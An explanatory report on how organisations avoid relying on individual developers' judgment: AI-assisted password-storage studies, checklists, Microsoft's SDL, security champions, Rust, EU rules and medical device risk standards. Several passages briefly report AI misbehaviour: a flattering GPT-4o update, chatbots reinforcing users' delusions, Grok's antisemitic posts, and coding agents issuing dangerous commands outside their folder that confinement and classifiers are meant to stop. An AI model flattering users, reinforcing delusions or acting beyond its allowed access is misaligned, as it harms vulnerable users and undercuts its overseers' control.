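Developers who don't know what a salt is can now ask an AI tool for code that includes one. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the password experiment to see whether developers still need to be told to store passwords securely. Their main study, in the first half of 2024, used 80 freelancers in four groups of 20. One group received only the task, and the other three were also told, respectively, to store the passwords securely, to use an AI tool, or to do both. Everyone was free to use AI tools, and 46 people did, mostly ChatGPT.

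The security instruction mattered as much as before. First submissions averaged 4.0 points in the group given only that instruction and 3.3 in the group that also had to use AI. Without the security instruction, the average was 0.3 in the group that had to use AI and 1.3 in the group that did not. The table shows how many participants hashed the passwords in their first submission, counted from the published results for each participant.

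| | Told to store passwords securely | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Used an AI tool | 22 of 24 | 3 of 22 |
| Did not use one | 8 of 16 | 3 of 18 |

Nearly all the developers who had the instruction and used an AI tool hashed the passwords. The tools made no visible difference among developers who did not have the instruction. The left-hand column probably exaggerates how much the tools helped, because people chose whether to use one. Seven people in the group with both instructions ignored the one about AI, and six of them also failed to hash the passwords. They may have read the task carelessly, and three of them believed their first version was secure.

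Developers were also poor judges of whether they needed the instruction. Of the 40 who received it, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway, but only 6 of the 40 who didn't receive it stored them securely. A manager who asks engineers whether they need reminding will therefore probably get the wrong answer.

In a smaller 2023 study, Yardim and colleagues also recorded the screens of 21 students. The recordings show how knowledge and attention still affected the code. One student without the security instruction asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt and several functional changes, and the student adopted everything except bcrypt.

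Two other students, who had received the instruction, wanted to avoid installing bcrypt. One asked ChatGPT how to hash a password with a random salt, got code that included one, and scored 5. The other asked only how to hash a password, got code without a salt, and scored 2. The salt accounted for the entire three-point difference. But an earlier answer from ChatGPT had explained salting to the first student, who therefore didn't need a course to ask the better question. Two more students knew nothing about salts but used them anyway because the code they copied included them.

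Prior knowledge seems to have helped most at the top of the scale. The only student to score 7 already knew about hashing and salting, read a specialist guide that recommended the Argon2 function, and then asked Microsoft's Copilot for code that used it. Nobody scored 7 in the earlier experiments with students and freelancers.

These experiments are already dated. The developers mostly asked a chatbot for code and pasted it into their own, whereas a coding agent in late 2026 can write and test a whole feature. Such an agent may well hash passwords even if nobody mentions security, and then the password result would no longer hold. Yardim and colleagues also did not vary training, so they cannot show whether a course makes people better at directing an agent.

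Agents will probably need instructions for longer where the right choice depends on something they don't know. An agent building a memory feature for a homework helper can follow every standard rule about storage and still not know that the users are 12 years old. The person who assigns the task has to know that the users' age matters and tell the agent.

The person who writes the task is often a product manager. In all the password experiments, the researchers filled that role, and one sentence in the task changed what many of the developers did. Training the few people who write tasks may therefore do more good than training every engineer who carries them out. Some companies give a similar role to a security champion, a developer in each team who has extra training. A product manager who knows that an agreeable chatbot can reinforce delusions could add a test to the plan for the memory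 feature, to check what happens when a user states a false belief and returns to it a week later. The engineers could run this test even if they had never heard of the problem.

Password storage is an easy case, however, because a developer who looks for a solution can usually copy a good one within hours. An engineer who reads the line about false beliefs can run the test, but if the chatbot fails it, she has no equivalent of bcrypt to install and would need to ask someone who knows about psychosis.

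## Do checklists help people who are not specialists?

A company could put the test for false beliefs on a checklist so that every team building a memory feature runs it, whether or not its product manager has taken a course. Checklists are inexpensive and take little preparation to use. They help people remember steps they already know how to carry out, and they set when each step happens, such as before a release rather than after the first complaint. They can also make it easier to speak up, because a junior engineer who asks whether anyone has run the test is only reading out the next item.

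A checklist cannot help a team judge a hazard that nobody listed. A team can work through every question about privacy, bias and offensive language without considering users' delusions. Staff may also lack the knowledge to assess a hazard that is listed. A psychiatrist can answer "Does the chatbot respond safely to a user in crisis?", but an engineer may say yes because the replies sound kind.

### Two planted flaws in 160 lines of code

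The password-storage experiments mostly tested people writing code. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a checklist helps people review someone else's code. They recruited 150 participants online, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience, and asked them to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. They had planted two flaws in the code. When a database query failed, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log. It also hashed passwords with MD5, the outdated function from the last section.

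The researchers divided the reviewers at random into four groups. The first group got no special instruction. The second read that the researchers were interested in security issues and got a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups got the same information as the second group, plus a checklist. The general checklist had 22 questions, adapted from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The tailored checklist had seven questions, all relevant to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed towards the two flaws.

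| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the error log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Counting both flaws, reviewers without the instruction made 8 of 66 possible detections (12%). The three groups with the instruction made 127 of 234 (54%), a rate about 4.5 times as high. The odds were 8 to 58 without it and 127 to 107 with it, a ratio of 8.6. The increase from 12% to 54% is still very large for an instruction of one or two sentences.

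Neither checklist added a statistically significant gain. This is surprising for the tailored list, because anyone who had read its seven questions knew roughly where to look. However, the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. By a rough calculation from the published regression, the tailored list could have multiplied the odds of finding MD5 by 0.4 to 4, which would change a detection rate of 61% to between about 41% and 86%.

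No group got a checklist without also being told to look for security problems, so the experiment shows only what a checklist adds for people who are already looking for them. At many companies, the checklist would be the only instruction. It would probably have much of the same effect as telling reviewers to look for security problems, because a reviewer who reads a page of security questions also learns that security matters in the review.

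The reviewers' explanations suggest why the lists added so little. Among those without the instruction, the most common reason for missing the error log was that they were focused on something other than security. The instruction fixes that without a list. The most common reason for missing the MD5 problem was lack of knowledge, which a checklist question can't always fix. For example, a checklist directed two reviewers to the right line of code. One decided that MD5 was a good choice, while the other was unsure enough to search the web to find out how strong it was.

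Of the 76 reviewers with a checklist, 32 found it helpful, and a few ignored it or read it only after finishing the review. The two security engineers who tried out the task beforehand read the code before the checklist and spotted both flaws. The only reviewer who found the error log mistake without any instruction worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about that exact mistake. One case is weak evidence, but those emails are also a form of staff training, and they are more specific than most courses.

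### The surgical checklist

Medicine has much larger studies of checklists that measure deaths instead of flaws in an exercise. In 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item surgical checklist. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items are steps that surgical staff already know, such as confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics within the hour before the cut and counting the sponges afterwards. Before the cut, everyone also gives their name and role, and the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each describe what could go wrong.

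*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by nearly half. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of publication. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. This allowed *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) to make the same comparison in 101 hospitals.

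| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| How the checklist arrived | A local project leader, training and a visit from the researchers | A public reporting requirement, with no compulsory team training |

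Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out a reduction close to the original halving of deaths, but a reduction of up to a fifth would still fit the data. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. That would easily justify a few minutes of talking before each operation, even though 200,000 operations were too few to confirm an effect of that size.

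### Why the two results differ

The experts quoted in Global News' *No gains from use of safe surgery checklist in Ont study suggests* disagreed about why the Ontario study found no gains from the checklist. The study's lead author thought researchers might have overstated the checklist's benefits, while the leader of the WHO effort and others thought Ontario had introduced it badly. Jason Leitch, clinical director of Scotland's health service, said "it hasn't been implemented properly". Surgical deaths in Scotland had fallen by 23% in six years, but its hospitals had adopted several measures together, so nobody knows how much the checklist contributed.

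There are good reasons to doubt that Ontario's surgical teams used the checklist as its designers intended. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, considered such figures unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues point out that most other studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training, or had used a much longer set of checklists that covered care from admission to discharge. Training of some kind was common in Ontario, though, where 97 of the 101 hospitals had a special programme to introduce the checklist.

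In the Dutch figures, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the checklist and did not fall among the others. This suggests that completing the list saves lives, but a completed list may also be partly a sign that the operation was going well, because teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is also more likely to die. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the list for 38% of emergency operations.

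The benefit may also have been smaller than the first study reported. Staff at the eight hospitals knew that researchers were measuring their results, and people often work more carefully when they know this. Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of an observer in the operating room made no difference, but staff knew about the study either way. At one of the hospitals in a high-income country, teams completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. A change in how often teams completed those steps cannot explain the drop, but better teamwork might.

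Publication bias may also have made the checklist look better. Thousands of hospitals adopted it, some were bound to improve by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish an improvement than a disappointing result. Of 101 hospitals in Ontario, six had significantly fewer complications after adopting it and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes. If only the six had published, the checklist would have looked like a success.

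Ontario also had less room for improvement, because about 61% of its operations were day cases, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. This only partly explains the result, since deaths among patients who stayed in hospital did not fall significantly either.

The checklist probably helps, but by much less than half and not everywhere. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reaches much the same conclusion. The clearest improvement in practice among the eight hospitals was in the timing of antibiotics, which patients received at the right time in 83% of cases, up from 56%. Three of the hospitals had to start giving the drugs in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. They made this change because the checklist's question about antibiotics exposed the problem and someone had the authority to reorganise the work.

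### Lists of risks for AI products

Early checklists for AI often dealt with fairness. In 2020 Madaio and colleagues designed one with 48 people who worked on AI products. They concluded that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of people already pushing for fairness. This was a design exercise, so it could not show whether any product became fairer.

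The people who write a fixed checklist do not know the product it will be used on. Several recent tools are meant to solve this problem by helping a team write a checklist for its own product, often with suggestions from a language model.

Privy is a tool for assessing privacy risks. Users describe a product, imagine how people might use and misuse it, choose the most important risks from 12 types and plan how to reduce them. In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one version as a plain worksheet and another in which a language model suggests uses and risks. They gave each version to 12 people who build AI products and are not privacy experts. The participants assessed either an assistant that summarises meetings or a feature that selects the audience for a social media post. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the assessments without knowing which version each participant had used.

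On a six-point scale, the experts rated the relevance of the risks at 5.1 on average when participants had the language model and 4.1 when they had the worksheet. They rated how well the plans addressed those risks at 4.4 on average with the language model and 3.4 with the worksheet. Three means "slightly disagree" and four means "slightly agree", so the experts were not convinced that the worksheet users' plans would work.

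The participants found the two versions about equally useful, but each had seen only one, so they could not compare them. A product team is in the same position and may be unable to tell that its list is weak. This is a problem for self-assessment questionnaires such as Meta's, where the product team also helps decide whether an expert needs to review the product.

Everyone in the experiment used some form of Privy, so the results do not show whether the worksheet is better than working without one. Some participants also accepted the model's suggestions unchanged, so the higher scores partly reflect information the language model supplied. A team can benefit from that information without learning anything, but it may then struggle to defend its list of risks when someone asks whether one justifies a delay.

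*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model rather than the product. Developers often publish a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. RiskRAG collects risks from the cards of similar models and from reports of real incidents, matches them to likely uses and suggests remedies. The researchers first asked 50 developers to write to a manager for permission to use a model in hiring, and 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to the risk section of an ordinary model card.

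In the main RiskRAG experiment, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts. They explained their choice, read about the risks and then chose again. Each person did this once with RiskRAG's report and once with ordinary model cards. Developers and designers explained their choices significantly better after reading RiskRAG's report, while the improvement among media professionals was not significant.

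However, the score for an explanation depended partly on how many risks and remedies it mentioned, and RiskRAG's report lists both. The researchers had also deliberately picked models of similar quality, so that neither was the right answer. The study could therefore measure whether people gave better reasons, but not whether they made better choices.

Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading the risk reports, but ordinary model cards also lowered confidence, and the difference between the two kinds of report was not significant. Rao and colleagues interpret the drop after the risk reports as a sign of more careful thinking. That would be welcome, because developers' confidence had little to do with the quality of their password code.

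*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that searches 2,034 past AI incidents for those that could happen again in a new product. For a digital wallet, the tool picked out a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A team building a wallet would probably not have looked there, because the two products have little in common except that both store private information. In the study, 21 graduate students and researchers sketched a plan for assessing a product's risks, used the tool and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. But people usually think a plan they have just revised is better, and the study had no comparison group and no ratings from anyone else.

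Tang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o rated the incidents RiskLens retrieved as more relevant than those from a simple text search in 86.2% of comparisons. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens. One of the researchers checked 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, so the judgments were not arbitrary. But the comparisons don't measure whether the incidents help a product team, which might find both sets useful or neither.

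Privy is the only one of the three experiments in which independent experts assessed the risks that people had identified. It provides fairly good evidence that a language model helps non-specialists write a better list of risks. None of the experiments followed a product to its release, so they don't show whether a better list changes what people ship. One Privy participant said developers would not want such a report to reach their leaders, because it would show what the developers had missed. Another expected leaders to decide whether to act on the risks or release the feature anyway.

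### When a checklist becomes a form

Rao and colleagues also examined 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 14% mentioned any risks, and 96% of those contained risk text copied from another card. Some copying is reasonable because an adapted model inherits many of the original's faults, but a developer who just pastes in the text has completed the section without asking what the adaptation changed. Ontario's reports of 100% compliance may have had a similar cause, since the province published whether teams had used the checklist, not what they had discussed.

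The wording of a checklist item affects how much work a team must do before ticking it. If an item for the memory feature reads "Have you considered vulnerable users?", the product manager can truthfully tick yes after a minute's thought. She can't do that if the item requires the team to run 50 conversations in which a user returns to a false belief after a week, attach the replies and name the clinician who read them. That work takes perhaps two days, so a company could include only a few such items and should keep them for the hazards that matter most.

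Someone who understands psychosis has to write that checklist item, and the team has to reach it while they can still change the design. The team also needs to know what happens if the chatbot fails the check. For example, the feature might stay off until the clinician agrees to turn it on.

Checklists need an open question to catch hazards that nobody has listed. On the surgical checklist, the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse each say what worries them about the particular patient. A product team could do the same for each launch, and the answers would be more useful than another page of boxes to tick. But the members of a surgical team notice different dangers because they come from different professions. If everyone at the launch meeting is an engineer or a product manager, they could discuss what might go wrong with a memory feature without anyone mentioning delusions.

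## How do software companies avoid relying on every developer's security judgment?

Software companies rarely have enough security specialists to put one in every team. *Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues) analysed 322 assessments of 211 companies, most of them large, that took part in BSIMM, an industry survey of security practice. The median company had 800 developers and six people in its software security group, or roughly one specialist for every 130 developers. Specialists cannot read all the code at that ratio, so companies have made teams pass a security review before release, given some developers extra training, and adopted tools that make certain mistakes hard to commit.

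### A review that can stop a release

In 2004, Microsoft introduced its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), probably the best-known process of this kind. It has five phases, preceded by staff training and followed by a plan for responding to attacks. Microsoft says every phase includes mandatory checks and approvals.

Suppose a team uses this process to build a homework helper that stores its conversations with pupils. In the requirements phase, the team writes down that only the pupil may read their stored conversations. In the design phase, it diagrams where the conversations are sent and stored, and asks how an attacker could reach them at each point. During implementation, it uses approved encryption functions and scans the code for known mistakes. In verification, it attacks the running program, for example by sending it malformed messages. Before release, a final security review checks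 that the team has done all this and knows whom to call if something goes wrong.

Microsoft's 2010 guide, *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL*, requires a product to pass a final security review before launch. A security adviser from outside the project decides whether it passes. If the adviser and the team can't agree about an unmet requirement, the team must either deal with it before launch or take the dispute to executives, who can overrule the adviser.

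OpenAI's expert testers apparently had no such power over the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If they had, they could have forced an executive to accept the risk openly. But this kind of gate checks a product against written requirements, and OpenAI had none about flattery at the time, so the update might still have passed.

In its one-year report on Windows Vista, an early product of the full SDL process, Microsoft counted 66 vulnerabilities disclosed in Vista's first year, compared with 119 in the first year of Windows XP, which predated the SDL. The 45% fall is encouraging, but the count depends on how hard people looked for flaws. For example, if outsiders found one in five of XP's flaws but one in nine of Vista's, both systems would have had about 595 flaws. The figures could also understate the improvement, since more people were probably looking for flaws in 2007 than in 2002. Microsoft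 had no version of Vista built without the SDL for comparison.

Raw counts have become even less useful since then. By mid-November 2026 the year's total of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge. A company that searches its own code harder will report more flaws, so the increase doesn't mean developers became twice as careless. Microsoft planned to build advanced AI models into the SDL by April 2026 to find vulnerabilities, according to itelio's *Microsoft Security Exposure Management Secure Now*. But attackers still exploit about 1.4% of the total, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

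The final review also suited slower release schedules. When the SDL began, Microsoft released products every two to three years, according to Telkom University's *Microsoft Security Development Lifecycle (SDL)*. Microsoft (2024) describes a continuous version of the SDL, and the company now combines automated controls with human security reviews. AI companies have a stronger reason to automate, because one employee can change a system prompt in minutes. But automated checks, like checklists, miss hazards that nobody listed.

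### Security champions

A security champion is a developer on a product team who has extra security training and serves as the team's link to the specialists. Champions can answer routine questions, raise security when the team plans a feature, review risky changes and escalate the ones they can't judge. *Exploring the Shift* describes networks of champions that also include architects, testers and software managers. In 2021 the 128 companies in BSIMM had more than 3,000 specialists and 6,000 champions, according to TechBeacon's *BSIMM12 is here*.

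Synopsys, which published BSIMM at the time, reported that companies with champions scored 25% higher on average in the survey's 14th edition. It described this as a measurable impact of the champions, but the figures don't establish that they caused the difference. A company that already takes security seriously is more likely to start a champions programme and to do the other things the survey counts, and large companies can more easily afford both. Champions may well help, but the same gap could appear even if they didn't.

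The score also counts security activities, such as code review and testing by outside attackers, rather than flaws in the finished products. A champions programme is itself one of these activities, so if companies without champions average 40 activities and those with them average 50, the programme accounts for one of the extra ten.

Every company in BSIMM also volunteered for the assessment and already had a security group, so the survey provides little evidence about start-ups to which neither applies. Even these companies sometimes drop practices they have adopted. Weir and colleagues found that compulsory code review for all projects was among the five developer activities that companies most often adopted between assessments, and also among the five they most often dropped.

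A large company with 100 product teams could get better evidence quite easily. It could give a champion to each of 50 randomly chosen teams, then have the same outside testers attack all 100 products a year later. This experiment seems to be uncommon, which is a little surprising given that the BSIMM companies employ thousands of champions.

### After the consultants leave

A security champion stays with the team, unlike an outside consultant, who leaves after the training. In *Can security become a routine?*, Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) followed a software group after consultants had attacked its product, reported the vulnerabilities and trained the developers. The developers understood security better afterwards, but their routines did not change. They dealt with the reported flaws as part of stabilising the product, but security remained intangible when they built new features.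 They agreed that something should change but defended the way of organising work that prevented it.

*Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, by Weir, Becker and colleagues, describes consultants whose job was to challenge and teach a group of about 15 people, not to advise it on changing its routines. This tested what expertise could do without reorganisation.

The same research group saw a similar pattern in a team of 37. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) reports that consultants spent two months attacking the team's product and found 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of them critical. A month after handing over the results, the consultants ran a three-day workshop for 23 of the team. The team fixed only 4% of the vulnerabilities before the workshop and about 77% in the two months after it, although the release schedule may explain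 the timing.

Six to ten months later, the developers said they were more aware of security but could not name a specific change in how they worked. One of the seven groups within the team had added a reminder to consider whether a new feature might have introduced vulnerabilities. Nobody could name a person responsible for the product's security. One developer answered, "All of us [are responsible], or not?" Another said of security work, "if we did not do it, nobody would notice". Managers had watched the number of open flaws, so the developers reduced it. The managers then went back to asking for features.

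Each study covers a single team and has no comparison group. Their findings still fit the pattern at Meta and OpenAI, where knowledge had little effect when the people who set priorities wanted something else.

Weir, Becker and Blair (2022), in *Incorporating software security*, tried to influence those priorities directly. They ran three workshops, about five hours in total, for 88 developers in eight organisations. In the first, the developers played product managers who had to choose security improvements on a limited budget. In the second, they answered "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" for their own product and voted on which threats were most likely and most damaging. In the third, they worked out how fixing each main threat would benefit the business.

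The third workshop was included because product managers find it hard to weigh a new feature against a warning that something terrible may happen. Only two of the 50 selling points the developers thought of were about avoiding a disaster. One web company began offering its customers gold, silver and bronze security packages, and used ten questions to work out which one each customer needed.

Interviews about three months later suggested that product managers had become notably more engaged with security in four of the eight groups and somewhat more in two others. Whether a product manager had attended made almost no difference. Groups led by their own line manager improved most, though with only eight groups this could be chance. The researchers relied on participants' own accounts, had no comparison group, and say they have no evidence that the products became safer.

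Safety may also be harder to sell in AI products. Business customers will pay for encryption, but a chatbot that disagrees with its users may lose some of them, as OpenAI found in October 2025.

In the earlier trial, Weir and colleagues went back to two of their three teams after a year. One team had added an automatic check for known flaws in third-party code, and it still ran every time the team built its software, without anyone having to remember it. The same team had begun studying a list of common vulnerabilities, one at a time, but stopped because it had no time to fix what the developers noticed. It had also secretly appointed someone to plant flaws for reviewers to find, but ended this after wrongly accusing someone of sabotage over an honest mistake.

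### Making the mistake hard to commit

A safe default is a tool or setting that makes the secure choice unless someone deliberately changes it. Programming languages are the clearest example. In C or C++, developers have to make sure themselves, every time, that data fits in the space reserved for it. If a program writes 120 characters into a space reserved for 100, the extra 20 overwrite whatever is next to it in memory, and an attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take over the device.

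Rust, a newer programming language, adds a check that normally stops a program before it writes past the end of a block of memory. Its compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, also rejects most code that would use a piece of memory after giving it up. Developers get both protections even if they have never heard of the attacks that exploit these errors.

Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust instead of rewriting the old ones, because new code tends to contain more vulnerabilities than old code. In 2019, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities, according to Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025). By November 2025, the share had fallen below 20%, according to Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than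 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't fall just because other flaws increased.

Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, and people have had much less time to search the Rust code. But even if there were another 49 flaws in the Rust code, its rate would still be about 100 times lower.

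About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where developers can do things the compiler can't verify. That is about 200,000 of the five million lines, which would contain about 200 vulnerabilities at the historical rate for C and C++. Google is adding a unit on unsafe code to its Rust course. The safe default therefore narrows the need for training to unsafe code and the developers who write it.

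Rust also seems to save time. Google's developers spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The languages weren't assigned at random, and teams may have picked Rust for easier projects. Still, a developer with a deadline has little reason to avoid a safe tool that doesn't slow her down, whereas reviews and checklists usually do.

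Software libraries can likewise prevent other mistakes, as a ready-made function did for the least expert student in the password experiments. Microsoft's current SDL practices include requiring proven security features, languages and frameworks, according to *Microsoft Security Development Lifecycle* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Somebody still has to choose the default, and a bad choice affects every product that uses it. But a company with six security specialists can have them spend a month on that choice, which it couldn't do for each of the thousands of security decisions its developers make in a year.

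### Making the manufacturer answer for it

Safe tools and reviews cost money, so companies need a reason to pay for them. In 2023 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and its partners published voluntary guidance asking software manufacturers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. Under this principle, if burglars watch a family through a camera that still has its shared factory password, the fault lies with the company that shipped it that way rather than the family that never changed the password.

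The European Union has made manufacturers legally responsible for the security of their digital products. Its Cyber Resilience Act, in force since 10 December 2024, covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to apps. The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to meet security requirements in planning, design, development and maintenance, and handle vulnerabilities throughout the product's life, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. Some products will need an outside assessment before sale. The Act also requires secure default settings.

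One duty, in force since 11 September 2026, requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

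These duties fall on the company, regardless of which developer wrote the flaw or what training she had. That gives executives a reason to stop relying on individual developers' security judgment, although three months of reporting is too short to show any effect on products. The Act covers only security. A manufacturer might have to report a flaw in an app that exposed pupils' stored conversations to attackers, but not a chatbot's agreement with a user's delusion, because that is not a vulnerability attackers could exploit. Other laws, including those written for AI, would have to address it.

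### Which AI product choices could have a safe default?

Microsoft announced in February 2026 that it was extending its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) to AI. AI Era's *Microsoft SDL*, an unofficial summary, reports that the company gave seven reasons why its older controls do not transfer directly to AI.

Some safe defaults should carry over quite well to AI agents. They work best when software can enforce a rule without understanding the situation, which is often possible with an agent's permissions. For example, an operating system can confine a coding agent to one folder. Unless the confinement has a flaw, the agent then can't delete files elsewhere, however badly it misreads a request.

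The classifier that Anthropic made the default in Claude Code gives a weaker guarantee than confinement, because it has to judge each action and sometimes misses a dangerous one. The two work better together. If an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous commands and 700 of them reach outside its folder, confinement stops those 700. If the classifier then catches 89% of the other 300, the rate it achieved in Anthropic's trial, 33 get through, compared with 110 if the classifier were used alone.

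Confinement also makes the agent less useful, so users will ask to widen its access. Developers who approved nearly all of Claude Code's requests would probably approve most requests for wider access too. A company could reduce the problem by making wider access expire at the end of each task.

The table lists some defaults that a company could set for its product teams, and the judgment that each one leaves to people.

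| Choice | Possible default | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's permissions | One folder and no access to the internet | When a task justifies more |
| Memory | Stored details expire after 30 days | Which details could feed a delusion |
| System prompt | A second person approves each change, and 1% of users get it first | Whether the new wording is safe |
| Age limits | Users of unknown age get the teen version | How many adults to inconvenience |
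| User feedback | Clicks never exceed a fixed share of the reward | What share is low enough |
| Launch date | The feature stays off until the safety tests have run | Which results count as a pass |

The default for system prompts might have caught the change behind Grok's antisemitic posts. Catching it would have required no expertise in extremism, since almost anyone who read the first few posts would have seen the problem. The default for memory would help less, because the chatbot stores a belief again each time the user repeats it, so a belief repeated every week never expires.

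The judgments in the last column mostly concern the model's behaviour, which has no equivalent of a compiler check. A compiler applies a precise rule to the whole program before it runs, but nobody knows how to write "do not reinforce a delusion" as such a rule, because the right answer depends on who is asking. For example, "I believe you" may be a good reply to a teenager who reports abuse but a dangerous one to a man who reports radio signals in his walls.

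Companies can train a model to tell such cases apart, and better models probably will. But companies can only check the result on samples. If a chatbot gets through 200 test conversations about delusions with no bad replies, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each had one such conversation a week, 8,400 of them would get a bad reply at that rate. Each model update could also change the rate, so the team would have to rerun the test every time.

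A company still depends on people for these choices. Security practice offers a trained champion in the team and a review that can stop a launch, but both would need different expertise here. The workshop question, "Who might do what bad thing to whom?", is about harm from an attacker, and developers could answer it without training because they already knew a fair amount about attacks. A team planning a chatbot's memory would have to ask whom the feature could hurt when it works as intended and nobody means harm. Engineers are much less likely to know that, so the team's champion should probably learn from a psychiatrist as well as from the security group.

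## Whom do medical device rules hold responsible, and what must that person know?

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer, is the classic example of why safety should not be left to good engineers alone. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which patients received massive overdoses. Some died and others were seriously injured. The software contained errors, and the manufacturer, AECL of Canada, had left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had. AECL later added a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if the radiation reaches an unsafe level, regardless of what the software is doing.

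Leveson and Turner criticise the common belief that "any good engineer can build software". But they point out that coding errors like AECL's are unusual. In most computer-related accidents the requirements were wrong, often because they left something out. A programmer can find many coding errors by testing, but she may need to know how doctors work to notice a missing requirement in medical software.

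In 1990 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set rules for how companies design medical devices, as well as how they make them. Those rules took effect in 1997. Device laws in several countries now include rules on who must be competent, who must review a design and who is responsible for the result.

### Estimating a risk, step by step

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Its steps resemble those in the ISO/IEC guide, but it goes further by requiring companies to document their reasoning and keep checking it after the device is released.

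Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI tool that summarises discharge notes, the records a hospital writes when a patient goes home. The company first writes down the intended use, which is for family doctors to read the summary when deciding on further treatment. It also writes down the misuse it can foresee, such as a busy doctor reading the summary without opening the full note.

Next, the team lists hazards. The summary might give the wrong dose, include another patient's results or leave out an allergy. The team then works out how each hazard could lead to harm. For example, if the summary omits a penicillin allergy, a doctor might prescribe penicillin and the patient might have a severe reaction.

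To estimate the risk, the team can split the probability of harm into how often the dangerous situation arises and how often it leads to harm. If 1 summary in 2,000 omits an allergy, 1 omission in 500 causes a reaction, and hospitals produce 5 million summaries a year, there will be 2,500 omissions and, on average, 5 reactions each year. The team must also consider severity, since an allergic reaction can be anything from a rash to a fatal collapse. If one reaction in 50 is fatal, the tool will cause about one death every ten years.

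An engineer can measure the first probability by running the tool on 20,000 old notes and having a program check whether each recorded allergy appears in the summary. She should find about ten omissions, but the count could easily be anywhere from 4 to 17 by chance, so she may want a larger test.

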